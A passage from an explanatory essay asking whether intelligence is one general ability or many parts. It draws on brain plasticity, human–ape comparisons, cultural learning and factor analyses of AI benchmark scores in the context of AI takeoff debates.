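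People who are blind from an early age are a more striking case, because their visual cortex takes on a task unrelated to sight. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex of such people as they read Braille, and the readers made more mistakes. Sighted people given the same pulses could still recognise raised letters by touch.

Children can also adapt to losing half of the cortex. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested about 40 people who had had this operation in childhood, and reported in 2022 that they recognised both words and faces with more than 80 percent accuracy on average. In most adults the left hemisphere matters more for words and the right for faces, but it made no difference which one these patients had kept. They did do worse than people with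 two hemispheres, possibly because both skills had to fit into half the space. (Years of epilepsy can't have helped.)

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his forecast of a sudden local takeoff on the view that the cortex is "more-or-less" a single learning algorithm.

### Regional differences and built-in biases

Later counts have not supported Rockel's constant. In 2010 Christine Collins and colleagues counted the neurons in whole hemispheres from several primates and found that neuron density varied a good deal between areas, especially in the monkeys most closely related to us. Guy Elston also found that some neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex have up to 16 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive signals, as similar neurons in its main visual area.

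These differences don't refute a common learning rule, because the same rule can run on larger and smaller networks. A 2023 study by Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues found the same 24 broad types of cell in all eight areas of the human cortex it examined, but in different proportions. The visual area was again the exception, with some specialised cells of its own. We could describe this as one design with different settings in each area. It's still unclear how much those settings matter, and copying the design without them might not work.

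Genes begin to set up the areas before the senses have any influence. In mice, a protein called FGF8 normally spreads from the front of the developing cortex and helps determine where each area forms. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source near the back, and some of the mice grew a partial second copy of the area that receives touch from the whiskers. The input from the whiskers hadn't changed, so input alone can't explain where areas form.

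Recovery from early injuries shows similar constraints. Elissa Newport and colleagues studied teenagers and young adults in whom a stroke around the time of birth had destroyed the usual language areas on the left side of the brain. They reported in 2022 that these people understood sentences as well as their healthy siblings. In almost all of them, language had developed on the right, in the mirror image of its usual position. If any piece of cortex could learn language equally well, language should have ended up in more varied places.

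Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion, or 19 percent, are in the cortex. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which helps control movement and probably contributes to thinking. The cerebellum's circuits are even more repetitive than those of the cortex, so its large number of neurons doesn't imply thousands of different mechanisms. The deeper parts of the brain are small but far more varied, and they control hunger, fear and sleep, among other things.

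Some of these deeper parts may influence what the cortex learns. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues showed that babies less than an hour old turn their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with scrambled features. The cortex is very immature at that age, so the researchers suspected that an older pathway beneath it was responsible. A crude preference like this would give the cortex plenty of faces to learn from.

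Recordings from adult animals show both specialised and widely shared activity during the same task. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to show where a striped pattern had appeared. At first, signals about the pattern were mostly in visual areas, but signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. An area can be active without contributing much, so the recordings don't show that the whole brain was needed to make the choice. Cipolotti and colleagues point out that scans often show language activity on both sides of the brain, though damage on the left usually harms language far more.

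### How one learner acquires many parts

The brain area used for reading is the clearest example of a specialised part that can't have evolved for its job. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned to read. Yet in people who can read, a small area low on the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words, and damage there can leave someone unable to read but still able to speak and write.

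In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better people could read, the more strongly this area responded to words. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in readers, possibly because the two skills compete for space.

The reading area appears in nearly the same place whatever script people read, and its connections help to explain why. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. From each child's brain connections at five, they could predict where the reading area would be at eight. The children had no module for reading at first, but the place where the area would develop was already well connected for it.

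In monkeys, even the brain areas that respond to faces depend on experience, although monkeys and people have needed to recognise faces for millions of years and might be expected to have an innate module for it. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues described monkeys that they had raised without letting them see a face. (The people who looked after them wore welding masks.) The monkeys developed areas that respond to hands, which they had seen, but not the usual areas that respond to faces.

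An adult brain can therefore contain many separable parts that evolution did not have to design one by one. Hanson could point to the adult's areas for reading, faces and language, and to injuries that remove one of these abilities while sparing much of the rest. Yudkowsky could point to how similar tissue in a child acquires very different skills from different input. An engineer copying the adult brain would have to reproduce all of those parts, while one who understood how the child learns could let most of them develop.

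The engineer would still need whatever the child starts with. Besides a learning rule, that includes the chemical signals that lay out the cortex, connections that suit some areas to particular jobs, and preferences that direct a newborn's attention. Nobody knows how many of these a general learner needs. If a few are enough, one team might find them all, but if the rule works only with hundreds of them, each carefully adjusted, a team that discovered the rule would still have to find and adjust the rest.

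## Did a small change make humans far more capable than other apes?

Evolution had produced most of what a child's brain starts with long before there were any humans. Chimpanzees have the same general kind of brain, yet only humans have built cities and nuclear reactors. For Yudkowsky, this contrast is strong evidence that a small improvement in a mind's design can make it better at almost everything. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano, in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, argued over how much it shows about AI. The argument has five premises:

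1. Humans and chimpanzees separated too recently for evolution to have added much new machinery.
2. Their brains have much the same design.
3. Humans are far more capable.
4. The reason is that each human brain is far better than a chimpanzee's.
5. People who build AI are likely to come across a similar jump.

The third premise is hard to dispute as a description of whole societies. The others need checking.

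### Six million years

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, or roughly 240,000 generations at 25 years each. In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that natural selection could replace one version of a gene with a better one about once every 300 generations. At that rate, the human line had time for about 800 replacements. Many biologists now think selection can work faster, so the number is only a rough guide.

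Either way, there was time for one decisive change or hundreds of modest ones, but probably not for thousands of complicated new mental organs, each needing several new genes. So if human intelligence has thousands of parts, either our ancestors already had most of them or people must learn them.

### More of the same tissue

In rodents, bigger brains have bigger neurons, so a brain's weight rises faster than its number of neurons. In primates, the neurons stay about the same size. Azevedo (2009) reports that a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tons. A primate brain with the same number of neurons would weigh 1.45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 73 kilograms, which is close to a human being. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, therefore calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

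*Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for humans, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. Totals like these can mislead, because an elephant has about 251 billion neurons but only 5.6 billion are in its cortex. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*. The cortex has the same layers in humans and other great apes, with the same proportions of different cells in them. But humans also seem to have more cortical areas, and more varied ones, so the human cortex may not be just a larger copy of an ape's.

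Neuron numbers also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies that counted neurons in the human cortex, and in each one the highest count was at least twice the lowest. This is about the same ratio as between an average human and another great ape. Some of this variation must be measurement error, but if much of it is real, neuron count alone can't explain why every human society has language and no group of other apes does.

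Researchers disagree about whether the front of the brain grew more than the rest in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures that put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 percent of the human cortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. Mariana Gabi and colleagues counted neurons instead and found that the prefrontal region had not grown more than the rest, Neuroscience News reported in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016).

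Hanson has pointed out that it is risky to judge a design by what fills most of its space. He told AI Impacts that a program of 100,000 lines might spend 90 percent of its time running 100 of them. If a brain worked the same way, the mechanisms it used most would take up most of its volume, and rarely used but essential ones would be easy to overlook. Two brains could therefore look almost identical and still differ in a small part that matters a lot.

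### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Very small genetic changes can make a cortex larger. Its neurons come from progenitor cells in the embryo, which first divide to make more progenitors and later to make neurons. One extra round of the earlier division doubles the progenitors, and so can roughly double the neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes lab-grown tissue in which one phase of this division took 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells. It suggests that small changes in how genes are regulated extended the brain's growth before birth.

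Humans also have some genes that chimpanzees lack. The best studied is ARHGAP11B, which arose as a partial copy of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues put it into mouse embryos. The embryos produced more of an important type of progenitor, and in some of them the normally smooth cortex developed folds. The team later traced this effect to a single-letter change in the gene's DNA. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex.

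This is impressive evidence that one small change can produce more brain tissue, but it is much weaker evidence about ability. The researchers ended the marmoset pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Mice that grew up with the gene did better on some tests of flexible memory, according to a 2021 study by Lei Xing and colleagues, but their overall ability was still that of a mouse. ARHGAP11B is also only one of several candidates for what enlarged the human brain. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that a different stretch of DNA, which humans carry in many copies, drove much of the growth.

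A larger brain also needs more food. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other apes can't get enough energy to support many more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit. A gene for a bigger cortex would have been a disadvantage to an ape that couldn't get enough food to support the extra neurons.

### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether individual humans are smarter than other apes at everything. It compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The children could talk but were years away from reading and school. If a bigger brain improves thinking in general, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every task. Herrmann's team expected them to be ahead only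 in social skills, which children then use to learn everything else from other people.

| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out where a reward is from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
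| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children had no overall advantage with physical objects, and the chimpanzees were much better at using a stick. But the children did better on several tasks that required working out a cause before touching anything. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the special human skill might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

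The social gap depends heavily on a single task. The overall social score averages three scales, and one of them consists only of watching and copying, which each participant did three times. Without that scale, the children's average falls to about 69 percent and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49, which cuts the gap from 39 points to 20. The children would still be well ahead, but much of the 39-point gap comes from how readily they copied an adult human.

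The apes also had to learn from and communicate with a member of another species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies had found no sign that this mattered, and that the apes were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects. Shyness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the children may still have found human demonstrations easier to follow than the apes did.

The equal physical scores are less informative than they look, because lucky guesses were possible on 90 percent of the physical tasks, compared with 33 percent of the social ones. If a reward is under one of two cups, an animal that knows where it is 20 percent of the time and otherwise guesses will average 60 percent. An animal that knows twice as often, 40 percent of the time, will average 70 percent, which is only 10 points higher.

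Results from other species add to this doubt. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which unexpectedly did about as well as the apes. A macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, less than a quarter of the estimate for a chimpanzee. Either a chimpanzee's extra neurons do little for physical and social reasoning, or the tasks are too easy to reveal their effect. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar scores for ravens.

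The age difference is harder to fix. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while a two-year-old's brain has years of growth left, so a large general advantage might appear later. But older children and adults have also had years of teaching, and a test can't easily separate the effects of teaching from those of brain growth.

Researchers have also looked for a general factor within other species. In 2017 Judith Burkart and two colleagues reviewed this work and argued that there was reasonable evidence for general intelligence in rodents and primates. Mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly. The results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010 Herrmann's team found no general factor in its data, but in 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees most of the same tasks and found one. A general factor doesn't show how many parts a mind has, in people or in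 other animals. But if other animals have general abilities, humans may have extended these older abilities without needing a new mechanism for generality.

### Knowledge that no single brain invented

People with brains of roughly modern size lived for some 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Human brains can't have changed enough since then to explain modern technology, so most of the difference between a hunter-gatherer band and a country with nuclear reactors must come from accumulated knowledge.

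The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe much of their ability to knowledge built up over generations. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate a fern called nardoo, as the local Yandruwandha people did. But they probably didn't prepare it the same way, and raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men had normal human brains, but they lacked the Yandruwandha's accumulated knowledge and died in a place where the Yandruwandha had long lived well.

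Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks children's early social skills make this accumulation possible. Each child can learn what earlier generations discovered and occasionally add something. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities we think of as distinctively human.

A slight improvement in copying can make a skill last much longer. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will last an average of ten generations. At 95 percent, it will last 20. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives this example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland.

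The effect is even greater if existing skills help people invent new ones, because a small difference in how many skills a group keeps can then determine whether its technology grows or almost disappears. Suppose a group invents four new skills each generation for every hundred it has. If it keeps 95 percent of its existing skills each generation, its stock shrinks by 1 percent a generation, and more than 99 percent of it is gone after 500 generations. If it keeps 97 percent, its stock grows by 1 percent a generation and is about 145 times as large after 500 generations.

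Hanson similarly thinks humans passed a threshold through modest improvements in watching others, matching their movements, controlling their hands and making precise sounds. He doesn't think this required a new brain architecture, and says a human without culture wouldn't be much better than a chimpanzee overall.

Hanson may be going too far there. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes and taught some of them to use signs or symbols, but none learned nearly as much as a child does. Hanson accepts that chimpanzees lack something. So the difference between human and chimpanzee brains must matter, even if it mainly determines how much each individual can learn from others. It doesn't have to be large enough to explain technology such as nuclear reactors by itself.

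### What natural selection was favouring

Christiano objects to the last premise, that AI developers should expect a similar jump. Chimpanzees that fed themselves and raised healthy young left more descendants, and a talent for engineering would have helped little with either. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but nothing would have made those changes spread. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge that benefits everyone.

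AI developers, by contrast, want useful machines. Christiano expects them to adopt anything that makes a system more general as soon as it helps, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive. The first general AI would then be weak, and people would see it improve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly concludes that if evolution had selected for the things humans are good at, it could probably have produced a humanlike but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

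In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that the human brain evolved for jobs like chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, but can also design nuclear plants. He concluded that a small addition to an ape's brain can produce abilities far outside the range that selection favoured, regardless of why evolution took so long to find it. He also argued that a design with 95 percent of the right ingredients need not have even 10 percent of the effect, since chimpanzees don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the moon.

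Human brains show that such a design exists, but not that AI developers will find it before they find weaker versions that are already useful. Yudkowsky himself called it "very plausibly true" that AI will become general at a lower level of sophistication than our ancestors did. But he disagreed about what follows from this, arguing that a company that saw an exciting result might immediately give the system a hundred times more computing power.

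Ngo doubts Christiano's argument for a different reason, which is that developers may want general ability and still miss a simple way to get it. AI researchers, for example, largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in 1969. Ngo also asks whether anyone would have predicted, before seeing an example, how much culture could do for apes. He gave only a 30 percent chance that people would continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. But he also notes that people can make up for what an AI lacks, which is a reason to expect smoother progress. An animal that can do only half of what it needs to survive will die, but a program that does half of an accountant's job is still worth buying because a person can do the rest.

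The cultural account also supports Christiano's view. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, points out that before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. Evolution could change only where the next animal's learning started. Once people could pass on what they had learned, progress was bound to speed up enormously. Engineers don't throw away everything an AI has learned after each small change to its design, so AI progress doesn't face the same obstacle. Language models also learn from a huge written record of human culture from the start.

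Brain size is a poor guide to AI for a similar reason. An ape couldn't easily find the food for three times as many neurons, but a company can buy more computers whenever it expects them to pay off. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a huge amount of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A sudden jump would then need another cause, such as a new algorithm that made the same hardware far more useful.

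### A small last step

The genetic experiments and the arithmetic of culture make it believable that a small change can have a huge effect on a system that is already nearly complete. That is the strongest version of the argument that survives. This evidence doesn't show that each human is vastly smarter than each chimpanzee, or that AI still has a similar threshold to cross.

The size of the last step is also weak evidence of how many parts came before it. Yudkowsky's sketch of how a human mind might come together includes perception, imagination, a store of concepts, and memories of events and skills, all of which he thought chimpanzees already had, and then adds reflection. Those earlier parts evolved over hundreds of millions of years. An AI project would need substitutes for most of them, whether designed or learned, before one small change could have such a large effect.

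## Do AI models have one general ability or many separate ones?

Studies of apes and brain injuries give only indirect evidence about how AI will develop, but researchers can test AI models directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, such as several hundred maths problems or programming exercises. In recent years a few teams have applied Spearman's method to the scores, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects.

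### Spearman's method with models as the pupils

Researchers look for a general ability by running a factor analysis on a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do best at maths also tend to do best at law and programming, a general factor will appear.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that if models had a separate mathematical ability, two maths benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a geography quiz. If maths scores correlate just as strongly with geography scores as with each other, they are no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from general ability.

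In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues tried this with 29 language models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56. The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as one might expect with so few models. The comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a model.

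A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut the list to 591, mostly by removing near-duplicates. They tried to group the benchmarks by the abilities psychologists use to describe people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A general factor, which accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores, worked much better. They needed only one other factor, which combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. So the divisions psychologists found in people don't automatically apply to models, which is a problem for anyone who grades AI on a list of human abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

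Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated this analysis with 156 models and ten newer benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition maths, programming, following instructions and using software tools. A standard check on how many factors to keep supported keeping only one. That factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent in people.

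The loadings ranged from 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94, for the graduate-level science questions. One programming benchmark had a loading of 0.93, and multiplying this by the science loading gives an expected correlation of 0.87 between the two, which is higher than the correlation Spearman found between French and classics. On these figures, a model that is good at one academic subject is very likely to be good at the rest.

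### Two unrelated skills that improve together

Most of that pattern could appear even if the skills had nothing to do with one another. Here are eight imaginary models, four of them a couple of years older than the others:

| | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20 | 20 |
| Older model B | 20 | 40 |
| Older model C | 40 | 20 |
| Older model D | 40 | 40 |
| Newer model E | 60 | 60 |
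| Newer model F | 60 | 80 |
| Newer model G | 80 | 60 |
| Newer model H | 80 | 80 |

Among the older models, those that code well are no more likely to translate well than those that code badly, and the same is true among the newer models. But across all eight models, the correlation between coding and translation is 0.8, because the newer models score 40 points higher on both. With five skills correlated this strongly instead of two, the first principal component would explain 84 percent of the variation.

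The same thing happens if the two groups differ in computing power instead of age. Companies have spent more on training nearly every year, so newer models tend to be trained with more computing power, and both differences raise every score.

Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary well because both increase with age. With models, a researcher can subtract the score expected for a given date or size and check whether what remains still correlates. In the example, subtracting each group's average leaves every score 10 points above or below zero, and the correlation disappears. Haznitrama and colleagues don't report such a correction, so their 75 percent includes any contribution from date and size.

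### What remains after removing date or size

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) corrected for date. Its main analysis used 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 percent of the variation.

Release date alone explained from 47 percent of the variation in scores, for school arithmetic, to 72 percent, for graduate-level science. Competition maths scores rose by an average of 34 points a year. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component then explained 77 percent of the remaining variation. All ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71, so models that scored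 above the trend in one subject tended to do so in the others.

Kearns corrected for model size, using 4,395 models with public parameter counts. The models were tested on 19 tasks from one benchmark of difficult puzzles, including following a chain of people who accuse each other of lying, spotting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of code draws. Before the correction, scores on any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. The strongest correlation, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking things up in a list. The weakest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and the puzzle about liars.

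Model size explained 52 percent of the variation in scores on the task it predicted best, picking the funniest misspelling of a famous name, and 12 percent on the puzzle about liars. After Kearns subtracted the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative, but most of the general pattern remained.

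Neither study corrected for both release date and model size, and correcting for one doesn't remove the effect of the other. Companies often release a large and a small version of a model on the same day, and a recent small model can beat a much larger old one because it learned from better text or for longer. Correcting for both would presumably weaken the general factor further.

Correcting for a model's age or size can also remove too much. If engineers had found one general mechanism and improved it a little each year, every skill would rise over time, and subtracting that trend would remove the effect researchers were looking for. Researchers can use the corrected figures to see whether models of similar age or size still differ in general ability, but not to explain why models as a whole have improved so much.

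### Is the general factor only a stand-in for size?

Kearns thinks the dominant factor in AI models' scores is "illusory". In an ordinary factor analysis of 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several hidden abilities, and those abilities influence its scores. This analysis produced three substantial factors instead of one dominant factor, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent.

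These three factors make some intuitive sense. The first covers simple tasks, such as counting objects, which even fairly small models start to improve at. The second covers tasks that depend on grasping meaning, such as recognising sarcasm. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as tracking objects while people swap them, and is strong mainly in the largest models.

But Kearns's new model both adds size and rescales the scores so that progress near the top counts for more. Ignoring the allowance for guessing, a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for almost twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 percent, nearly the same as before. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. All three new factors rise with size, so they probably correlate with one another. A general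 factor might then reappear one level higher, as it did with Thurstone's primary abilities.

Kearns also tested the new model by predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average error was lower than an existing method's, but chance could easily produce a difference that size.

A simpler objection is that a factor that reflects size is still real, because engineers can change a model's size. If larger models are better at nearly everything, that is an important fact about how to improve them.

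### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer. Krakauer argues that general ability in AI peaked shortly before this and has since begun to split into specialities. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming:

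| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent is large, but the 64 percent figure comes from only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test it statistically. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. The early "rise" is no more reliable, since its first figure comes from only three models.

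Krakauer's comparison of the two middle periods is better. With graduate-level science added, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Those models came out within months of each other, so the date can't explain much. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies trying different designs and training models specifically for code. He showed that each period had a general factor, but didn't test whether the difference between the two could be due to chance.

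Models may also have become more alike in overall strength without becoming more specialised. Suppose a model's score on each of four tests is its general strength plus an unrelated quirk, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 10 points. If general strength has a standard deviation of 20 points, the tests correlate at 0.8 and the first component explains 85 percent of the variation. If later models have quirks of the same size but their general strength has a standard deviation of only 10 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component explains 63 percent.

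Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two middle periods, which probably left the models less room to differ. Krakauer points out that a benchmark is no longer useful for telling models apart once the best ones score above 90 percent.

He also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models give up some abilities to gain others, such as knowledge for code, but the arithmetic makes such a result almost unavoidable. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, just as a student who is above their own average in some subjects must be below it in others, however good they are at all of them. Five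 equally variable scores that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

Competition maths remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53. These correlations could reflect two narrower abilities beneath the general one, like those at the middle level of Carroll's hierarchy. But the correlation between maths and science fell from 0.92 in the first of Krakauer's two middle periods to 0.13 in the second. Either the abilities were changing quickly or seven models are too few to measure them.

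When he pooled models from all four periods, no second factor passed his test for being more than chance. The claim that reasoning models have split AI ability in two is plausible, but very little data supports it so far.

### Strong and weak in the same model

AI models can have startling gaps in ability despite a large general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models from 2025 tests that psychologists use on patients with brain damage. In one test, tokens are hidden in boxes, and each box holds each kind of token once. The test-taker must find all the tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The hard version had 12 boxes and two kinds of token, and the models could always see a full record of their earlier moves.

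The researchers also used Raven's matrices, which are pattern puzzles. They ran both tests once with pictures and once with the same kind of problem written as text.

| | Boxes, text | Boxes, pictures | Matrices, text | Matrices, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 63% | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | under 1% | 56% | 22% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | under 1% | 69% | 10% |
| People | 97% | 96% | 43% | 81% |

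The box test score is the share of tokens found, reduced for every avoidable mistake. The matrices were multiple choice with eight options, so guessing would score 12.5 percent. The human scores come from only eleven people on the box test and nine on the text matrices, while the human score on the picture matrices comes from an earlier study. Claude and Grok also did the matrices with step-by-step reasoning switched off, because they kept running out of space before answering.

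These details affect the exact scores but can't explain the overall pattern. People did much better on the matrices when they were shown as pictures, while all three models did much better when they were given as text. We wouldn't expect a person who searched the boxes almost perfectly from a written list to fail completely when looking at them.

In the hard picture version of the box test, Claude Sonnet 4 made 144 guesses per attempt, and on average 83 of them named a place where there was no box. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a written description along with the picture, its score rose from 63 to 99 percent. These results suggest that both models could plan a search but did worse because they had trouble reading the picture. Parts of a model can be complements in this way, so a weakness in one part can make the others look less capable than they are.

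All the models in the table have newer successors that may well read pictures better, so these scores should not be treated as the limits of AI. But they show how uneven a model can be while still ranking high on standard benchmarks. Across the ten models, the combined score on the researchers' tests correlated 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. The picture matrices alone correlated only 0.09 with that average, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

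In people, Johnson and colleagues found nearly the same general factor whichever set of tests they used. The AI studies haven't repeated that check with test sets that different teams designed independently. The ten benchmarks behind the 75 percent figure mostly test the academic and technical skills that AI companies compete on. A set with more image-based tests might well produce a smaller general factor.

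### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method that exam designers developed for comparing pupils who have sat different papers. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as ability increases:

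expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is 3 would be expected to score 73 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 27 percent on one of difficulty 4. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. The index can put all the models and benchmarks on one scale even though old and new models rarely take the same benchmarks, as long as enough models in between have taken both old and new ones.

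Under the formula, the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance. Haznitrama and colleagues' results include a clear exception. Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 49 percent of the picture matrices, while GPT-5 solved 28 percent. But in the easier version of the box test with pictures, GPT-5 scored 93 percent and Qwen3-VL scored 3 percent. A single ability score for each model could not predict both results, even though both tests use pictures.

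The index is still useful despite exceptions like this. If one factor explains three quarters of the variation, a single number summarizes a model's overall strength well and is a sensible way to track progress over the years. It is much worse at predicting whether a particular model can do a particular job. It also depends on which benchmarks it includes, since a weakness that no benchmark tests can't lower the score.

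Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers can measure how broadly capable a model is without assuming that it contains a thing called intelligence. An engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can average its results in the three sports without believing in "athletic intelligence". They add that an average can hide which tasks a model fails. One model might fail only the hardest tasks and another only trivial ones, yet both could have the same average, and most employers would care a great deal about the difference.

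One study compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles that some researchers treat as a test of intelligence, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that did best on one weren't reliably the best on the other. This is a reason to doubt that puzzles alone can measure general ability, though people's votes are also an imperfect measure because they depend on style and tone as well as skill.

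### A general factor without a general mechanism

Krakauer points out that Thomson's model produces a statistical general factor (g) without a single capacity that causes it, because tests draw on overlapping sets of independent parts. This applies to AI models as much as to people. In the random version of Thomson's model, the share of variation that g explains equals the average share of the parts that each test uses, so a figure of 75 percent would mean that a typical benchmark uses three quarters of a model's parts. A single cause could produce the same correlations, so we can't tell from the 156 models whether engineers could improve many skills at once by changing one thing.

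With AI, the shared influences can also come from outside the model. Suppose two companies each have one team preparing maths problems for training and another preparing programming exercises, and nothing a model learns from one set helps with the other. If one company has ten times as much money and spends it on both teams, its models will be better at both subjects, and maths and programming scores will correlate across the industry. The general factor would then reflect differences in budget. Controlling for model size wouldn't remove it, because the richer company might spend its money on better exercises instead of bigger models.

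Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with the popular benchmarks in mind. Both practices make it harder to infer a model's design from its scores. If a company improves its results on ten well-known benchmarks by working on each separately, the scores will look the same in a factor analysis as if it had found a better learning method.

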